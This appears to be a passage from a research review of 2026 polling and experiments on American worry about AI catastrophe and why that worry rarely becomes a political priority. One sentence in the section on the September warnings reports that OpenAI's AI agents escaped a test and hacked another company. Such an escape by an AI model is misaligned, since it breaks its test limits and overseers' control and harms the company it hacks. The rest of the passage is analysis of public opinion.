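| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their minds most, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts came from two people, so it could easily be chance. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, although an hour's discussion of such an uncertain question could reasonably have left them less sure.

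*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides only weak evidence about persuasion. Attendees chose to come, and there was no control group. People who answer the same question twice in an evening may also report a change because they think the organisers want one, though the surveys were anonymous. Soares and Kestin wrote the report, so the speaker was measuring the effect of his own talk. They list many of these problems, and nothing suggests that their figures are wrong. Still, an independent team should repeat the study with a comparison group that hears a different talk.

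The event also tested a different claim from Menon and Zhang's, so the results are compatible. Its survey measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, not when they expected one, while Menon and Zhang changed the date and measured worry about jobs. A long argument might persuade interested people that AI is dangerous even if a short text with a closer date does little to alarm anyone.

### Beliefs outside a survey

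Random assignment is the main strength of the experiments that used it. If one group reads a text, another doesn't, and their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is almost certainly the cause. But participants usually answer minutes after reading the text, and they read it because researchers paid or asked them to. In ordinary life, many would have scrolled past the headline, and others would have heard an expert contradict the text later that day.

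The control group had also heard of AI before the study. By March 2024, ChatGPT had been available for more than a year, and news about AI and jobs was common. Someone who had already read twenty such articles might not react to another, even if the first twenty had changed her mind completely. Menon and Zhang's result therefore shows that one more short text with a nearer date had little effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of forecasts.

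Survey answers also don't commit participants to anything. A participant can support a retraining programme without paying for it, or report worry without changing her savings or career plans. Hardly any of these studies observed what people did afterwards. Long-running surveys that follow the same people could help, particularly if they had answers from before an event such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Researchers could then see whose beliefs changed, whether the change lasted and whether those people did anything differently.

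Another gap in the evidence is how people react when a predicted date passes uneventfully. Experiments on learning from experience suggest that people worry less than they should after years without a disaster, and a forecast heard as "AI in 2027" gives them a specific date after which to stop worrying. In 2024, Menon and Zhang told about 600 people that AI would threaten their jobs in 2026. In January 2027, researchers could ask those people, and the group who had read 2060, how much they trusted the next forecast. Comparing the answers would show whether a missed date had reduced trust in forecasters.

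## Worry about AI catastrophe and its place among public priorities

Polls are a better test than experiments of the complaint that the public ignores the danger of an AI catastrophe, because they can show what a whole country thinks after years of messages, while experiments measure how people respond to a single one. By autumn 2026, most Americans said they were worried, contrary to the complaint, and many also thought a catastrophe was a real possibility. The complaint was closer to the truth about priorities, because few Americans put AI first among their concerns. Their actions in response to the danger are harder to interpret.

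### The same danger in five polls

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. But only 33% saw a high risk of extinction in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same autumn, and SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an earlier YouGov poll for Yahoo News.

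| Poll | Date and number of adults | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025; 1,770 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they haven't |
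| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Autumn 2026 | The risk of human extinction | 33% high |

Two of these results are 73%, but they have little else in common. The Reuters/Ipsos figure would include someone who thinks AI companies are careless about fraud but has never thought about extinction.

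The gap between 63% and 33% depends largely on which answers are counted. In the Politico poll, 17% of people called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report from Russian state media, adds that 15% thought the risk was small and 7% thought there was none. A headline writer could have used 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% from the same poll. The 37% in the top two categories are close to the 33% in the ABC poll and the 38% who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very concerned. Roughly a third of Americans seem to have taken the danger very seriously. Another quarter to a third gave milder answers, which only some headlines include.

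Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. She would probably tell YouGov that this was unlikely. But she might tell Public First that the risk was significant, and Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. She would be in the minority in the first poll and the majority in the other two without having changed her mind.

Converting these answers into probabilities is also unsafe. If "likely" means more than 50%, the YouGov result implies that most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity. But when Coleman and colleagues asked Americans for a number, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause within 100 years. The two surveys had different samples and only one set a deadline, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. Many people probably call something "somewhat likely" when they mean that it could really happen.

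Comparisons within one poll are more trustworthy because the same people are using the same scale. In the ABC poll, far more people saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or job losses (65%) than of extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves.

Support for policies also depends on which answers pollsters offer. Public First found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative but wanted to slow development, not stop it. Some people who choose a pause would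 evidently accept a slowdown if pollsters offered that option.

Polls from other countries are harder to compare. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults from 3 to 6 November 2026. In it, 18% said fears of AI escaping human control were definitely justified, 41% said they were more justified than not, and 31% said they were exaggerated. Losing control of AI does not necessarily mean extinction, and respondents may consider a fear justified without feeling it themselves. Still, the results give no sign that concern about AI is limited to Americans.

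The age pattern differs between the two countries. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. But WHDH's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that, in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than those over 60. Neither result should be attributed to a general trait of young people.

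### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and the next day Evan Hubinger published his p(doom) of more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to control how fast AI becomes more capable. According to SmarterArticles, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, as did Elon Musk. President Trump did not agree. When a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any", and he soon began calling such fears a hoax.

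In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About half of those in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

SmarterArticles offers weak evidence for its claim that belief in the danger "rose on cue". It compares YouGov's 53% from October 2025 with Public First's 63% from September 2026, but the two pollsters asked different questions with different answer scales. If you count only the people who told Public First that the risk was significant or almost certain, belief appears to have fallen from 53% to 37%.

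Questions pollsters had asked before show much smaller changes. The Straits Times reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the difference has a margin of about 4, so opinion may not have changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, much the same as in March. Fear of extinction could still have risen sharply, since neither question mentioned it. To measure that, a pollster would need answers to an identical question about human survival from just before 8 September.

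Even if those answers showed a clear rise, it would be hard to tell how much of it the warnings caused. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company. An election campaign was under way, and politicians were proposing to ban superintelligence. Worry about AI had also been growing for years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

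Nearly everyone had the chance to hear the news in September, so there was no control group. Comparing the 69% who followed the news with everyone else wouldn't reliably show its effect, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

The effect of Trump's dismissal is just as uncertain. The Express Tribune reports that 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of his voters therefore took seriously a danger he had just dismissed. They may not have heard or believed him, or even more of them might have worried if he had said nothing.

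A ten-point gap between the parties is small for American politics. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* found that 63% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans called climate change a very big problem in April 2026. The parties disagree more about what to do about AI than about whether it is dangerous. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, and WHDH reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If this continues, belief in the danger could also become partisan.

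Research on dread suggests that concern should fade between warnings, but this would have been hard to observe in autumn 2026 because the warnings kept coming. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes another warning, from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, who wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it.

### AI in the midterm elections

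In October 2026 Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters how important each of 11 issues was to their vote in the midterm elections. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The share of voters who called an issue extremely important was 50% for both the economy and healthcare, 47% for the war, about 40% for immigration and 29% for climate change (UA.News, *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*).

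AI doesn't appear in the UA.News summary of the poll. Climate change came last of the 11 issues, with 29% of voters calling it extremely important, so if AI was on the list, its share was at least that high. If AI wasn't on the list, the poll can't be used to tell where it would have ranked.

Pollsters often leave AI off their lists of national issues. It was not among the 13 national problems that Pew asked about in April. CNN's exit poll, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), found that 39% of voters cared most about the economy, 32% about democracy, 14% about immigration, 8% about healthcare, 4% about foreign policy and 3% about crime. These add up to 100%, so no share was reported for AI. SmarterArticles treats AI's absence from a Gallup list in March as a sign that people don't really worry about it, but respondents couldn't choose AI if it wasn't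 an option.

AI also ranked low when questions let people choose it, and these questions are better evidence. Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which people named their main concern in their own words. Government ethics came second to the economy with 9%, so at most 9% named AI. In an NBC poll in October, 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, as saying that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

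Public priorities had changed little after the election. UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%* summarises a Gallup poll from 4 to 19 November in which about 20% of Americans named living costs or inflation as the country's most important problem and 16% named the economy in general. AI is not among the problems the article mentions.

AI draws much more concern when people can rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults, ending on 4 October, in which half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. About as many (48%) were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs, and far more (74%) about petrol and energy prices. Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), a Greek news report, covers Chapman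 University's yearly survey of American fears, which first included specific questions about AI in April 2026. Fear that AI would harm politics ranked third, at 51.9%, and fear that it would harm the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%.

The two kinds of result are compatible, just as many people worry about road accidents but few name them as their greatest risk. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. A campaigner could say that data centres mattered to 56% of voters, and a critic could reply that they were the top issue for 3%.

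None of these questions were about extinction. People who fear AI's effects on politics, jobs or the price of electricity may rate it as a serious concern without believing that it could kill anyone. The best evidence on where catastrophe ranks is still the study by Coleman and colleagues, in which reducing the risk of human extinction ranked sixth among eight issues.

Votes can also understate how much people care about AI. WHDH reports that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling it. A voter who cares a lot about AI but sees no difference between the candidates has to choose on some other issue. This is compatible with Cygnal's finding that people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on.

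### A march in London and votes on data centres

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest ever held. SmarterArticles contrasts the turnout with London's population of nine million to argue that believing in the danger doesn't affect how people behave.

The march was small, but it took place more than six months before the September warnings, so the turnout isn't evidence that people ignored them. It was also in Britain, while the polls were American. And people can be worried about a problem without marching, as most people who worry about inflation have never joined a march against it.

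American opposition to data centres has been far larger. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. The 40 victories are therefore weaker evidence of national opinion than they seem, though national polls also show opposition. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

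Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities and explained their views in their own words. Probably few of these opponents were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
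| Distrust of AI or its industry | 13% |
| Higher bills for electricity and water | 10% |

Only about one person in eight mentioned distrust of AI, and that distrust could range from fear of extinction to dislike of technology billionaires. Someone who objects to a data centre's noise might object as strongly to an equally noisy warehouse.

People's stated reasons may be incomplete. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, accepts the complaints about water and electricity but thinks broader anxiety about AI also affects how people see data centres. The head of Cygnal heard people in focus groups call them "soulless". A survey could test this by describing the same data centre to everyone, with the same noise and water use, and telling only half of them that it was for AI. Until someone does this, the votes are good evidence that people will act against a nearby nuisance connected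 with AI, but only weakly suggest that they will act to prevent a catastrophe.

### The finite pool of worry

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a danger that worries people may not become a priority. One is that people can only worry so much, an idea that the psychologist Elke Weber and others call the finite pool of worry. An early study of Argentine farmers seemed to support it. When the farmers worried more about one kind of risk, such as the climate or politics, they worried less about another. If the idea is right, a war and high prices would make Americans worry less about AI.

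The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found no fall in their concern about climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023), including Weber, studied the United States, Italy and China and found that people who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about climate change too. But as public attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell. The time people spend reading and talking about a danger seems to be limited, but perhaps their worry is not.

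Pew's 2026 economic surveys are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. The table shows the share of Americans who were very concerned about each topic.

| Topic | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol and energy prices | 60% | 74% |
| Food and consumer prices | 66% | 73% |
| Housing costs | 64% | 66% |
| People unable to find jobs | 44% | 48% |
| The stock market | 18% | 21% |

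Concern about all five rose, by six points on average. If people had a fixed amount of worry, a sharp rise in concern about energy should have reduced concern about at least some of the others. But these concerns are closely related, because more expensive fuel raises other prices. Economic worry could still displace worry about something as different as AI. Researchers would have to ask the same people about both several times to find out.

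When the war with Iran moves up a place in a ranking of worries, something else must move down, even if people worry about it as much as before. Low rankings for AI are therefore not evidence that worry about the war reduced worry about AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms, which is another reason to doubt that one worry reduces another.

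### Votes for relief and for preparation

Politicians may have little to gain from preventing a disaster, even if voters are worried about it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared how American counties voted in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with how much the federal government had spent there on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent more on preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

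One likely reason is that people notice relief more than prevention. A family knows who sent it money to rebuild a flooded house, but it may not know that someone strengthened the levee that kept its house dry. When preparation works, little goes wrong, and voters may conclude that the money was wasted, as many people did after the year 2000 problem.

The finding has limits. Governments spent much less on preparation than on relief, so voters may not have heard of the preparation, and a well-publicised programme might win more votes. Natural disasters also return to the same places, so residents can learn what protects them. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it or receive relief. The comparison with natural disasters works better for smaller AI disasters, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a city's power, where a government could neglect prevention and still win votes for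 its response.

The AI polls can't test Healy and Malhotra's argument, which is about whether spending on prevention changes how people vote. The polls record what people say they want, and no government has yet spent enough on preventing an AI catastrophe for voters to reward or ignore the spending. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. That support may not give politicians a strong incentive to act, because people might also have told a pollster that they favoured stronger levees without later voting for the politicians who built them.

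The midterms provide only limited evidence. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. This may be because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with no advantage on the issue, or because candidates in difficult races were more willing to raise it.

### Fear without a useful action

People may also be frightened of a danger but see nothing they can do about it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they pay no further attention. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. They try to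 reduce the danger if both answers are yes, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

If Witte is right, a frightening message with no useful advice could do more harm than good. Tannenbaum and colleagues examined this in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put a typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also assured people that they could do something useful. It was also larger for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for repeated ones.

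But the researchers found no conditions in which frightening messages reliably backfired, and even messages without such assurance had some effect. This supports Witte's view that advice helps, but not the stronger claim that fear without advice makes people do less. In 2013, however, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had analysed only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and found that fear changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. But there were few such experiments, so the question isn't settled. Most of this research also concerns health, where people can usually do something to protect themselves.

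It is much less obvious what one person can do about AI. WHDH quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to replace drivers like him. He says that people relate to the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

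Two quotations don't establish what the public thinks, but the polls are compatible with them. Most Americans support safety standards for AI companies, so they apparently think the government could do something. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, and few people trusted either party more than the other on AI. Someone with these views may believe a remedy exists but not know how to help bring it about. None of these polls measured whether people thought their own actions could make a difference.

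The data-centre votes fit this explanation too. A ballot measure gives residents one thing to do, on one day, with a result they can see. Frightening messages were best at encouraging single actions like this. Someone with a vague fear of AI could vote against a data centre because it was the only part of AI on the ballot. But a neighbour could vote the same way to protect his well, and the vote count can't be used to tell the two motives apart.

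This explanation fits the AI evidence best of the three, though it doesn't fit all of it. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading about AI made people more worried about jobs but did not increase their support for the policies the researchers offered. A better test would give two randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI, then give one of them a specific bill to support and their representative's phone number. Researchers could give a third group the number without the warning, and count the calls from each group.
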